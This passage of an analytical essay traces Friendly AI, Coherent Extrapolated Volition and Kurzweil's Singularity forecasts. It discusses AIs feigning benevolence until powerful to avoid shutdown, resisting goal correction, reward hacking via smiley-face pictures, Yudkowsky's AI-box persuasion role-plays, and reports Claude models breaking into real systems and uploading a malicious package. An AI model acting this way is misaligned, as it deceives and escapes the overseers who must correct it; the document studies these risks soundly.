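According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, version 0.9 of *Creating Friendly AI* appeared on 18 April 2001, a set of guidelines on 14 June and version 1.0 on 15 June. The tax forms that name a "Friendly" AI cover 2000 to 2006, but they were written later, so they can't show what the founders intended in July 2000. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated his final break with his old views to late 2002. Elsewhere in the series he admitted that he was unsure of the years, and one reader who had followed events remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier.

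The 2005 date matches the institute's public activity. That year it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area and gave talks on AI and existential risk, including one at Stanford. Yudkowsky also wrote chapters for a book on global catastrophes. By then, Friendly AI had been the institute's published programme for four years.

Yudkowsky did not slow down at first when his goal changed. In 2001 he repeated his old arguments against bans and still wanted to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money. He did not accept until after late 2002 that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready."

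### Why intelligence does not bring good values

The institute's mature argument has three parts. The first is that a highly intelligent mind can have almost any goal. In 2002, Yudkowsky came to see an optimizing mind as containing a model that links possible actions to outcomes and a utility function that ranks those outcomes. Greater intelligence improves the model but doesn't change the ranking. He had made nearly the same point in 2001 with the example of a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet. This mind will set the sponge on fire. If it learns more about fire and water, it will act differently, but it will still want a wet sponge.

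Philosophers now call this the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky put it as "intelligence can be directed toward any compact goal" in a list of claims that he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny. He added that moral internalism, the view that nobody can recognise a moral truth without being moved to act on it, is false. Step 4 of the 1997 argument depends on internalism. If it is false, a machine could know every moral truth and have no interest in any of them. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and found the rest too full of jargon to judge. Philosophers still disagree about internalism, but the institute's position requires only that someone could build a machine that recognises moral truths without being moved to act on them.

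So far the argument covers only what is possible, not what people are likely to build. Its second part is meant to fill that gap by claiming that most goals give no weight to people, and that a powerful machine with such a goal would destroy them as a side effect. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and argued that the danger lay in how a superintelligence would use resources. People need energy and matter to survive. A superintelligence could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and people would die if another use of that energy served its goals better than keeping them alive. It might also act benevolent until it was powerful, because it could not pursue its goals if it were switched off, so early good behaviour would prove little about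 what it would do later.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI whose goal mentions people could still sacrifice most of what they care about. In his example, what humans care about has 245 components, *U*₁ to *U*₂₄₅. The programmers write down ten fine moral principles, which give the AI rough copies of the first ten components. Even if the copies are good, the AI has no reason to protect the other 235, and it will trade any of them away for a small gain in the ten. He mentioned the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots keep people safe but leave them no liberty. He thought even that outcome unlikely, because people careless enough to choose such goals would probably also botch the engineering and kill everyone.

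Third, Yudkowsky and colleagues expected most goals to be stable. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Similarly, an AI that considers replacing its utility function *U* with another, *U*′, has to judge the change by *U*. Its successor would no longer aim at *U*, so the change nearly always looks bad. This holds only if the AI can predict what a change to its own code will do. Such a machine will try to keep good goals through a million rewrites, but it will also resist people who try to correct goals that are slightly wrong.

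A reader of the 2008 essays who signed himself Roko objected that not every mind is an optimizer of this kind, and that he had seen no evidence that minds become one as they modify themselves. He gave the example of a program that outputs A, then B, then A again forever. It seems to have no preferred state of the world. Another reader replied that the program maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to alternation and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that if a utility function can score whole histories, then anything maximizes some function and the claim is empty. He had a point, and Yudkowsky conceded that humans are not utility maximizers. Gandhi's refusal is convincing because he has a settled and simple objection to killing. It is still an open question how far the argument applies to a mind with conflicting goals.

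### *Creating Friendly AI*

If a machine keeps its goals, its builders must get them right at the start, yet people make mistakes. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposed a way around this problem. It divided the work into content (getting particular decisions right), acquisition (building an AI that can learn what is right), and structure (building one that wants to learn it). In Yudkowsky's view, any AI clever enough to be dangerous would be good at learning, so he considered structure the problem unique to Friendly AI and lists of rules the least useful part of the work.

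Yudkowsky planned for bad luck, as a careful engineer would. A careful accountant assumes that few cars will use a new toll bridge, while a careful engineer assumes ten times the expected number, most of them heavy trucks. Yudkowsky likewise assumed that the AI would become superintelligent within hours or weeks and have its own nanotechnology, that the programmers would make fundamental philosophical errors, and that nobody would get a second try.

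The design has a single top goal, or supergoal, which is friendliness. Every other goal is a subgoal, and its value comes from the chance that it will lead to the supergoal. In one of Yudkowsky's diagrams, an action is worth 14.81 more than its alternative, so an event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to that action is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29, and loses value if the action does.

His main example is an AI that ought to spend most of its time improving itself, at the expense of helping the people around it. Yudkowsky told the programmers to ask themselves why they wanted the AI to improve. Their reason is that a more capable Friendly AI could do more good later, so they should give the AI that reason. Some invented numbers show how this differs from making self-improvement a separate goal rated above friendliness. Suppose that helping a person today is worth 1, the help that a more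 capable AI could give is worth 100, and a certain upgrade has a 50 per cent chance of leading to it. The upgrade is then worth 50, so the AI works on it. If the AI discovers that the upgrade would erase its concern for people, the chance of future help falls to zero and the upgrade becomes worthless. An AI that valued self-improvement at 50 for its own sake would still go ahead.

Sometimes a young AI will not see why a subgoal matters. The programmers can then tell it that subgoal B leads to goal A. The AI treats their statement as evidence and weighs it by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new data.

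The AI treats the supergoal similarly, taking its current description of friendliness as an estimate of what the programmers were trying to describe. Suppose that in the example they forgot to include children among the people the AI should help. An AI with a fixed goal would count adding children as a loss and try to prevent it, but one that treats the description as an estimate would learn from the correction and have no reason to resist. It can also examine where each part of its goals came from. A programmer's considered judgement is a good reason to keep a goal, but a typing error or a burst of radiation that flips a bit in memory is not.

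Yudkowsky added injunctions as a further safeguard. These are rules that the AI follows even when its own reasoning seems to go against them. People follow a similar rule when they always leave for the airport half an hour early. They usually don't need the extra time, but they can't foresee every delay, and missing a flight is much worse than waiting half an hour. An AI with the right goals should accept such rules, because it too would want to avoid a fault that made it unfriendly. Yudkowsky was impatient with programmers who thought about controlling the machine: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He also staged role-plays in which he played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human guard to release it, to show that confinement was no substitute for friendliness.

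Under this scheme, the AI accepts correction because it aims at what the programmers meant. If they get that aim wrong, so that the AI aims at, say, whatever they type, they will later be correcting a system that doesn't aim at what they intended. The scheme requires programmers to get less right at the start than a complete morality would, but they still have to get that aim right. Nobody ever built the system, and by 2004 Yudkowsky thought his earlier theory was "not even close" to right. Today's AI systems are neural networks, which have no separate list of goals where a programmer could look up the top one.

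### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

*Creating Friendly AI* said little about what friendliness is. Yudkowsky's working answer was that the AI should respect each person's will, which meant causing no involuntary pain or death and trying to grant requests. At the extreme, he imagined a "Sysop", a superintelligence that runs all the matter in human space like a computer's operating system and makes it physically impossible to harm anyone without their consent. Three years later he replaced this with a more ambitious proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), for what a superintelligence should do once somebody knows how to make it do anything in particular. He warned that deciding what it should do was the easier half of the problem and more fun to argue about, which made it a distraction.

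A person's volition, in his sense, can differ from their decision. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A does not help him. The AI is meant to work out what people would want under four conditions.

| Condition | What it corrects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| If we knew more | False beliefs | Fred would ask for box B |
| If we thought faster | Poor reasoning | After a week's thought, Fred would see a much simpler way to reach a banana than his contraption of ropes and sticks |
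| If we were more the people we wished we were | Desires that people disown | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it |
| If we had grown up farther together | Judgements formed in isolation | People change their minds by living and arguing with others |

The AI would extrapolate the wishes of every human being alive when it starts, about six billion people at the time, and the programmers' wishes would count no more than anyone else's. Yudkowsky argued for this by imagining that al-Qaeda had programmers good enough to build such a machine and careful enough to fear their own mistakes, and asking what advice he would want them to follow. Neither side could reasonably tell the other to adopt its values, so each could only ask the other to look past its present opinions and include everyone. Chimpanzees would be excluded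 at first, but humanity's extrapolated wishes might include them in the next round.

People will still disagree, so the AI weighs the coherence of their wishes instead of taking a majority vote. Coherence depends on how many people share a wish, how strongly they hold it and how consistent they are about it. A firm, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. It takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky wrote that if our unimaginably remote future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that is no reason to fill our lives with it, though it may be a reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have. Where wishes diverge because humanity has not yet decided what it wants, the AI leaves the options open. If it finds only chaos, it must not guess, but should call a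 programmer or shut itself down.

Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky partly took these rules back. He decided that they belonged to a pleasant world to live in, and that CEV should serve only as a starting point for working out what humanity would want to replace it. If people agreed strongly enough, they might rewrite the whole arrangement, and rules that forced a compromise would get in the way. For the same reason, he would not simply give each person their own extrapolated wish. Humanity could move from a collective procedure to an individual one later, but separate individuals would have no way to change the rules between them, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. He also worried that an AI that extrapolated only what is in the mind of a six-month-old might turn the child into a strange super-infant, because the idea that babies should grow into adults exists in their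 parents' minds, not their own.

Yudkowsky left open whether anyone should look at the result before it becomes irreversible. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would see the outcome and answer yes or no, but a good future may well look appalling to the judge. He thought that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people.

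CEV is a good answer to the complaint that a few programmers would impose their morality on the planet, but it shifts their influence to the definitions. Someone still has to define what it means to know more or to be the person one wishes to be, and Yudkowsky admitted that different starting definitions might lead to different, equally stable results. Nobody knows how much human wishes would converge, either. If they hardly do, a faithful CEV would do almost nothing, which is safe but gives no protection against the next AI project. The basic idea survived at the institute. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues still suggested an AI that does what we would have told it to do if we knew everything it knows. They pointed out that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

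### Hibbard: teach it to make people happy

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed what he thought was a simpler way. Engineers would build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, for which human happiness would act as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment.

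Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence with this goal might fill the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard found this absurd, since he thought a machine clever enough to rebuild the solar system should be able to tell a molecule from a happy person. In a reply quoted in *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that machines which recognise expressions more accurately than people do "will certainly not be fooled" by such pictures, and he accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason".

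The machine in Yudkowsky's example could tell that the pictures were not people smiling. But it seeks whatever triggers its reward, so if the pictures did that, it would make them anyway. What triggers the reward depends on what the simpler machines learned from ordinary human faces, and a high score on those faces is little evidence of how they would classify objects that no one thought to include. People could frown at the result to try to teach the machine better, but Yudkowsky argued that by then the reward from trillions of tiny smiles would far outweigh the frowns.

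Hibbard could improve the recogniser along with the rest of the machine, so that it comes to track real happiness. That would answer the objection about pictures but not the one about missing components, since a superintelligence whose only goal is happiness could drug everyone. His proposal fails as it stands, but he was right that machines can learn human categories from examples without anyone writing out a definition. The institute itself came to rely on this idea, and in its 2010 summary it suggested an AI that learns values by observing and questioning people.

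### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in a blurb for *Creating Friendly AI* that it was the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. He later worked at the institute, and in 2010 he published the best-known criticism of it from a near ally, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The scary idea is that building advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.

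Goertzel complained that the institute had never set out a rigorous case for this position, so he wrote one himself. It made three claims: a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people; human values are fragile, so a rough copy of them will soon drift into something that has no respect for the originals; and once AI reaches a certain level, it may well improve itself too fast for anyone to intervene. Goertzel accepted that AI was dangerous but doubted most of this case. He objected that engineers don't pick minds at random, and that a machine designed and brought up by people should end up much more like them than a random mind would. He was not convinced that human values are so fragile, and he doubted that anyone could prove a real AI safe. He preferred to build early systems, study how they behave and develop the theory from there.

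The institute claimed less about proof than Goertzel's phrase suggests. Yudkowsky and his colleagues agreed that nobody can guarantee an AI's effects on the world, but they hoped to guarantee what it is trying to do. An engineer inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue can't show that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but might well show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones.

Goertzel had the stronger argument about random minds. We can't infer anything about the minds engineers produce from the fact that most possible minds are indifferent to people, just as we can't infer anything about aircraft from the fact that most possible arrangements of metal can't fly. The institute's real argument is about near misses, and it depends on how fragile human values are. A mind that cares about nine tenths of what people care about might be safe to live with or catastrophic, depending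 on what is in the last tenth and how much power the mind has. Neither side had any evidence on this in 2010.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had raised a more practical worry in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that people who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so someone less careful would build one first and the institute's work would make no difference. Yudkowsky answered that friendliness was not a part to be added to a finished AI, because "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." Another commenter said that there was no point in being the first to build something that kills you. Both replies are fair, but neither answers Legg's forecast, which has held up. MIRI itself now says that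 the problem is not on track to be solved before the leading companies build smarter-than-human AI.

### Evidence from current models

The companies have in effect taken Goertzel's route of building systems, watching what they do and adjusting the training. Some of what they have learned counts against the early institute. The AI company Anthropic now does something close to what Yudkowsky mocked, which was reciting moral principles to a machine as if to an attentive student. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) describes a document that explains in ordinary language why Claude models should act in certain ways, and that Anthropic uses to train its generally available models. A language model has absorbed a vast amount of human writing, so it has much of the background needed to understand the principles, which the machines Yudkowsky had in mind would have lacked.

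The document's content is closer to Yudkowsky's views than the method is. It replaces an earlier list of standalone principles, which is the kind of list he warned against, though it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, the models should generally put safety first, which for Anthropic means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic gives safety this priority because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Yudkowsky gave much the same reason in 2001 for a goal system that accepts correction. The constitution states what Anthropic hopes for, and how much of it the models have taken in can be judged only from their behaviour.

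The record on that is mixed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had disclosed the cases between 30 July and 9 September. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. British government testers reported a separate case that is not among the four.

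The incidents fit the institute's claim that an AI can cause harm without malice. According to Anthropic, the models were recklessly pursuing their tasks, and training in good values did not reliably stop them. The incidents are weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. The mistaken instructions may explain part of what happened, and the tests supplied the tasks, so the cases don't show models pursuing goals of their own. Since people still choose which values to train into each new version, the incidents also don't show whether a mind that redesigned itself would keep its goals, or whether it would let anyone change them.

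## Kurzweil's position: steady acceleration and merger with machines

Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, so that the superintelligence of the 2040s will be humans with greatly expanded intelligence. The institute, by contrast, feared a machine mind that would be separate from people and might have no use for them. Kurzweil is an American inventor who built a reading machine for the blind and a synthesizer that imitates a grand piano, and he later joined Google. He began studying technology trends to work out when to launch his inventions.

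In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) called himself a singularitarian, using his own looser definition, which carries no duty to act. He found being a singularitarian an "alienating and lonely experience" and denied that he was offering a doctrine. He thought the Singularity's main implication for his own life was that he should stay alive to see it. He took supplements and medication to slow his ageing until biotechnology could extend his life, and he expected nanotechnology to extend it further. But he agreed with More that singularitarians should not wait for the Singularity to solve today's problems.

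### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's theory rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he explained in *What's Your Law?* (2004) as positive feedback. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, and the next stage uses them, so progress speeds up exponentially. Evolution produced people, who produced technology and now use each generation of it to make the next. In a remark quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expected the 21st century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress instead of 100. Doubling the pace every decade gives about that figure. Ten years at twice the pace of 2000, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times add up to 20,460 years of progress at the 2000 pace.

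Kurzweil's best evidence is the falling price of computing. In *Where will technology lead us?* (2002), he described putting 49 famous computing devices from the past century on an exponential graph. The acceleration began with electromechanical calculators, long before the integrated circuit, and continued through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. Moore's law was therefore only the fifth stage of a longer trend, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said a mobile phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful than the computer he had shared as a student, a billionfold gain per dollar. He expected another billionfold gain in the next 25 years.

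The price of computing has kept falling through four changes of technology, so the trend probably doesn't depend on any one of them. But cheaper computing doesn't necessarily make everything else change as quickly. In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, published as *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky said he thought the changes between 1930 and 1970 were bigger than those between 1970 and 2010. Computing became enormously cheaper in the second period, so if he is right, Kurzweil's graph doesn't measure the general speed of change.

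### How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

Kurzweil dates the Singularity by measuring intelligence in calculations per second (cps). He estimates that 10¹⁶ cps would be enough to reproduce what one human brain does. Rounding the human population up to ten billion gives a total of 10²⁶ cps. He compares this total with the new computing capacity the world will buy in a year.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
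| What $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| World spending per year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| New capacity per year | 10²⁶ cps | 10³⁵ cps |
| Compared with all human brains | About equal | A billion times as much |

For the early 2030s he also gives a higher figure, 10²⁹ calculations per second, which allows for specialised chips and shared computing over the internet. He does not count the early 2030s as the Singularity, because matching human capacity is not yet "a profound expansion of our intelligence". He chose 2045 because he expects computing to reach a billion times human capacity by then, which he does consider a profound expansion.

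The date depends heavily on how fast the price of computing falls. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about thirty doublings. Elsewhere in the book he says that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every year. At that fixed pace, thirty doublings from 2032 would end in 2062. He gets 2045 because he thinks the doubling time is shrinking, and it has to average about five months to meet that date. His estimate for the brain matters less, because the 10¹⁹ cps he gives as the requirement for simulating every neuron in detail raises the target a thousandfold but, at five months per doubling, would delay the date by only about four years.

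The choice of a billion is harder to defend. Kurzweil writes of the "knee" of the exponential curve, but the curve grows at the same percentage rate throughout, and the position of the knee depends on where the graph ends. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys starts at 1 and doubles every year. It reaches about a thousand after 10 years, a million after 20, a billion after 30 and a trillion after 40. On a graph that stops at year 20, the line looks nearly flat until about year 15 and then shoots up. On a graph that stops at year 40, the same bend appears at about year 35, and the first 20 years are indistinguishable from zero.

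So anyone who wants a date for the Singularity has to choose a threshold on grounds other than the curve itself. If capacity doubles every year, a millionfold gain takes about 20 years and a billionfold gain about 30. A shrinking doubling time makes the curve steeper but does not by itself create a point where the curve breaks. A function with a mathematical singularity does have such a point. For example, 1/(10 − *t*) equals 1 when *t* is 9 and 100 when *t* is 9.99, and is undefined when *t* is 10.

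Kurzweil could answer with the definition he gives in a Q&A about *The Singularity Is Near*, which places the Singularity at the point where technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human minds to follow. That definition is sensible, but he would have to show that people lose track at a billion and not at a thousand. AI Impacts reconstructed his calculation step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. The group thought his date might make some sense as a latest date for something disruptive, but could not see why the events he forecasts for the early 2030s would not already be a profound transformation.

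### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil thought machine intelligence would require software as well as hardware. He expected the software to come from the brain, which engineers would scan in ever finer detail, eventually with tiny robots ("nanobots") travelling through its blood vessels. He thought the task manageable because the genome, once compressed, holds at most about 100 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. He could also point to early successes. For example, researchers in Texas had simulated part of the cerebellum with more than ten thousand neurons, and the simulation learned to link a tone with a puff of air to the eye much as people and animals do.

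The same nanobots would later extend the brain from inside. The non-biological part of a person's mind would grow exponentially while the biological part stayed the same, so by the mid-2040s most human thinking would be non-biological. Kurzweil still calls the result human. He argues that his opponents cannot say where humanity would end. In his view, someone with one neural implant is surely human, so it would be odd to draw a line at 650 million nanobots. He thinks a person is a pattern, since the body's particles are constantly replaced and only their arrangement lasts.

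But even without a sharp line, something could be lost along the way. The philosopher Susan Schneider, quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". Kurzweil's own theory leaves room for this worry, because it treats a person as a pattern, and a billionfold expansion would change that pattern a great deal. He relies on the change being gradual.

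### Where Kurzweil and the institute part

On his website, Yudkowsky wrote that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law". The only threshold he cares about is when AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement. He told Horgan that nobody has a graph of progress towards it, so nobody can know whether it is near or far.

Kurzweil accepted the logic of the argument for a runaway AI but disagreed about the timing. He suggested that a hundred people from a shopping mall, asked to improve human intelligence, wouldn't get far even if they had the brain's design. A hundred scientists and engineers would do better, and a million who thought much faster than people would do better still. A machine that passed the Turing test in 2029, by conversing well enough to be taken for a person, would be more like the people from the mall. It would need time to acquire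 the specialists' skills, and the great expansion of intelligence would come only in the mid-2040s.

The example explains some delay, but hardly sixteen years. Kurzweil himself stresses that machines can pass on what they have learned in seconds, so the first artificial engineer could quickly be followed by many more. AI has also developed in a different order than he imagined. The models of late 2026 write complex software and have solved famous open problems in mathematics, so in these fields they already resemble the example's scientists more than its shoppers.

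Yudkowsky did not expect the first superhuman minds to come from merging either. He told Horgan that cars had existed for a hundred years before engineers could start to fit a horse with a robotic exoskeleton, and that such a horse would still lose a race against a car. He also doubted that the first strong AI would be based on discoveries about the brain, comparing it to the first aeroplanes, which did not look like birds. So far he has been right about both. The strongest AI systems run in data centres with no connection to anyone's nervous system, and their makers train them on text and other data without scanning a brain. But Kurzweil was partly right about the design, because he expected fairly simple learning systems that acquire most of their complexity from experience, and modern neural networks fit that description.

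Kurzweil and Yudkowsky disagree most sharply about what happens if nobody takes special care. Yudkowsky thinks the outcome will not be good by default, and that the people in charge may have no immediate incentive to do the hard work of making it good. Kurzweil expects the constructive uses of technology to outweigh the destructive ones, as he thinks they do today.

### What Kurzweil says about danger

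Kurzweil is confident about the future, but he takes the risks seriously. He left engineered diseases out of a book he wrote in the 1980s because he didn't want to give anyone ideas. In 1998 he gave the manuscript of a later book to Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Its account of future dangers alarmed Joy so much that he wrote a famous article calling for limits on the most dangerous technologies. Kurzweil says that in debates with Joy, he often spends most of his time defending Joy's view that the dangers are real. He has urged Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defences, and he supports narrow bans, such as one on most machines that could copy themselves in the wild. He rejects bans on whole fields because he thinks they would require a totalitarian government and drive the work underground.

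Kurzweil wrote that superintelligence "innately cannot be controlled" and that there will be no absolute protection against it. He called Yudkowsky's proposals for Friendly AI useful for discussion but thought that nobody could yet guarantee an AI's values. His remedy was an open market in which technology advances by small steps and each step has to win acceptance. He argued that AI that develops this way, inside human bodies and throughout society, "will reflect our values because it will be us".

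The market tests whether customers like a product, but not how a system will behave once it no longer needs customers, which was the institute's worry. Kurzweil also took some comfort from defences against computer viruses, which have kept up in an almost unregulated industry. But those defenders learn from attacks they survive, and he accepted that nobody could recall a self-improving AI.

The merger would be a better safeguard if it came before superintelligence. But according to the publisher's summary of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil now expects AI to become superintelligent during the 2030s and people to be able to connect their brains directly to it by 2045. Superintelligence could therefore exist for years before people can merge with it. In a passage quoted in The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, Kurzweil warns that if people fail to meet the challenges, "our very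 survival is in question".

### How the forecasts have done

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions and judged 86 per cent of them correct. His admirers often repeat the figure, as in Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, a promotional newsletter by his co-founder at Singularity University. He had some impressive successes, such as predicting that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 2000, which Deep Blue did in 1997. But he graded himself, and the percentage counts easy and hard forecasts equally. His forecasts of AI and related technologies for specific dates are a better test. Most of those below come from the 2005 book, and the one for 2020 is from Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*.

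| Forecast | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers powerful enough to simulate a brain | 2020 | Met by the largest machines on his estimate of 10¹⁶ cps, though nobody has simulated a whole human brain |
| Full nanotechnology, able to build products molecule by molecule | About 2025 | Missed |
| Nearly all routine physical and mental work automated | About 2025 | Missed, though AI now does a good deal of the mental work |
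| Virtual reality that engages every sense and passes for real | Late 2020s | Far off |
| AI at human level | 2029 | Plausible |
| Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Kurzweil's most important forecast, human-level AI by 2029, has held up very well. When he first made it in 1999, many AI researchers thought it wildly optimistic. Whether AI has already reached human level depends on the definition. Kurzweil's includes moving through the physical world and responding properly to emotions as well as reasoning, and no single system yet does all of this at a human level. In arriving at the date, he expected nanotechnology to come a few years before human-level AI and help supply its hardware and brain scans, but AI has come this far without it.

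The economist John Quiggin is more sceptical. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) reposted his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book under the motto that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. This criticism does not apply to Kurzweil, because he has not moved his dates. The Singularity was forty years away when he published the book and is now nineteen years away. itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report from September, reports that he still expects human-level AI around 2029 and the Singularity by 2045.

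Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045 but changed the threshold. In 2005 he chose that year because he expected machine intelligence to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence by then. In the 2024 book and the Hungarian report, the threshold is a millionfold increase in people's intelligence. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing. But if the date came from a calculation, a target a thousand times lower should have brought it forward, by about ten years if the doubling time is one year. Either he now expects slower progress, by just enough to offset the lower target, or the date no longer depends on the original calculation.

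Kurzweil still makes bold forecasts about ageing. In June 2026, he said that ageing could stop being a one-way process within about a decade, as Hopewell (2026) reported in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*. He also advises a company that makes brain-computer interfaces, but in his most recent statement, which Fortune published in November, he said the merger with machines had already partly happened. He said that people have put language and purpose into a machine, and since "it did not come from Mars", the machine is a way for people to expand who they are. On this reading, an AI counts as part of humanity because humans made it, even if it has no link to anyone's brain. That makes the merger much easier to achieve, but it removes the reason to find it reassuring, since an AI that people made could still act against them.

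## Transhumanists who expected no sudden break

Kurzweil predicted a date for the Singularity and Yudkowsky tried to make it happen sooner, but several well-known transhumanists doubted it would happen. They agreed that machines would probably outthink people one day, but most disputed that everything would then change at once, and some also thought it unhealthy to wait for such a moment.

The best record of their doubts is *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, from September 1998, a few months before Yudkowsky gathered his first supporters. In it, the economist Robin Hanson complained that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Two weeks of open discussion on the Extropians list followed. Hanson had also invited I. J. Good,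 who did not comment.

### More and Hanson on speed

Vinge found that most people doubted machines would ever reach the human level but readily accepted the rest of his argument once they granted that. Max More, by contrast, was sure that human-level AI would come at some point but saw no reason to expect a quick jump from there to superintelligence. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not used it to make anyone much cleverer. An AI that merely thinks faster might do no better, because a community of researchers can already divide up work that would take one person too long. He thought large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

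He added that a superintelligence would change the world gradually even if it appeared suddenly. It would need money and people's cooperation, and would have to wait for experimental results. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly rose, because they first had to reorganise their work.

The argument about cognitive scientists is the weaker of the two, because they cannot edit their own brains or make a thousand copies of a gifted colleague, whereas an AI is software that people can copy and alter. The argument about the slowness of the world holds however clever the machine is, but only while it has to work through people. Vinge thought it plausible that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on those who stayed behind.

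Hanson objected on economic grounds to the assumption that intelligence stays equally hard to improve. Under that assumption, an engineer that keeps making itself 1 per cent smarter takes less time over each round, and its intelligence reaches infinity on a finite date. Hanson thought the task gets harder because people try the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve quickly and then ever more slowly. Better computers had in effect made engineers smarter for decades, but chips had become harder to design at the same time, so Moore's law had not sped up.

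On the list, Hanson challenged Vinge's dates. He said most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might create almost unimaginable minds given a billion years, but Vinge expected much the same within a few decades, followed by a few years of upheaval. Hanson took Vinge's argument about faster simulations to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that human progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers became vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth.

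Finney (1998) answered that computers might so far have done too small a share of the world's thinking to matter, and that they would do most of it within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then, if computing power kept growing at its present rate, it might double about every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge. An economy that doubled every two years would grow by about 41 per cent a year, so Hanson's alternative to a Singularity leaves room for a change far more abrupt than the industrial revolution. (His own growth models, in Hanson (1998), *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, put a possible shift to much faster growth about a century and a half away.)

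### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky, who turned nineteen during the debate, was the most enthusiastic of the thirteen commentators. He wrote that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity. He considered More's objection the best anyone had raised, and his attempt to answer it had grown into *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, explained his answer with three quantities: power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the hardware the AI has, efficiency is how well its code uses that hardware, and intelligence is the result. A more intelligent AI can write more efficient code, which makes it more intelligent on the same hardware. At what he called the Transcend Point, each gain in intelligence leads to another gain at least as large. He expected the AI to get stuck before that, probably because it did not yet understand its own architecture, and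 then to pass the human level in "a sharp snap upwards".

For example, the builders might write such clumsy code that the AI needs a hundred times the brain's computing power to be even crudely conscious. If it then makes itself as efficient as the brain, its existing abilities take up only 1 per cent of the hardware, leaving the rest for new ones. But if the builders write very good code, the AI might reach human level on a tenth of the brain's power, with no spare capacity, and stay there for years, though Yudkowsky thought ten was the limit. His own model therefore allowed for a long pause at the human level, and whether that happened depended on quantities nobody had measured.

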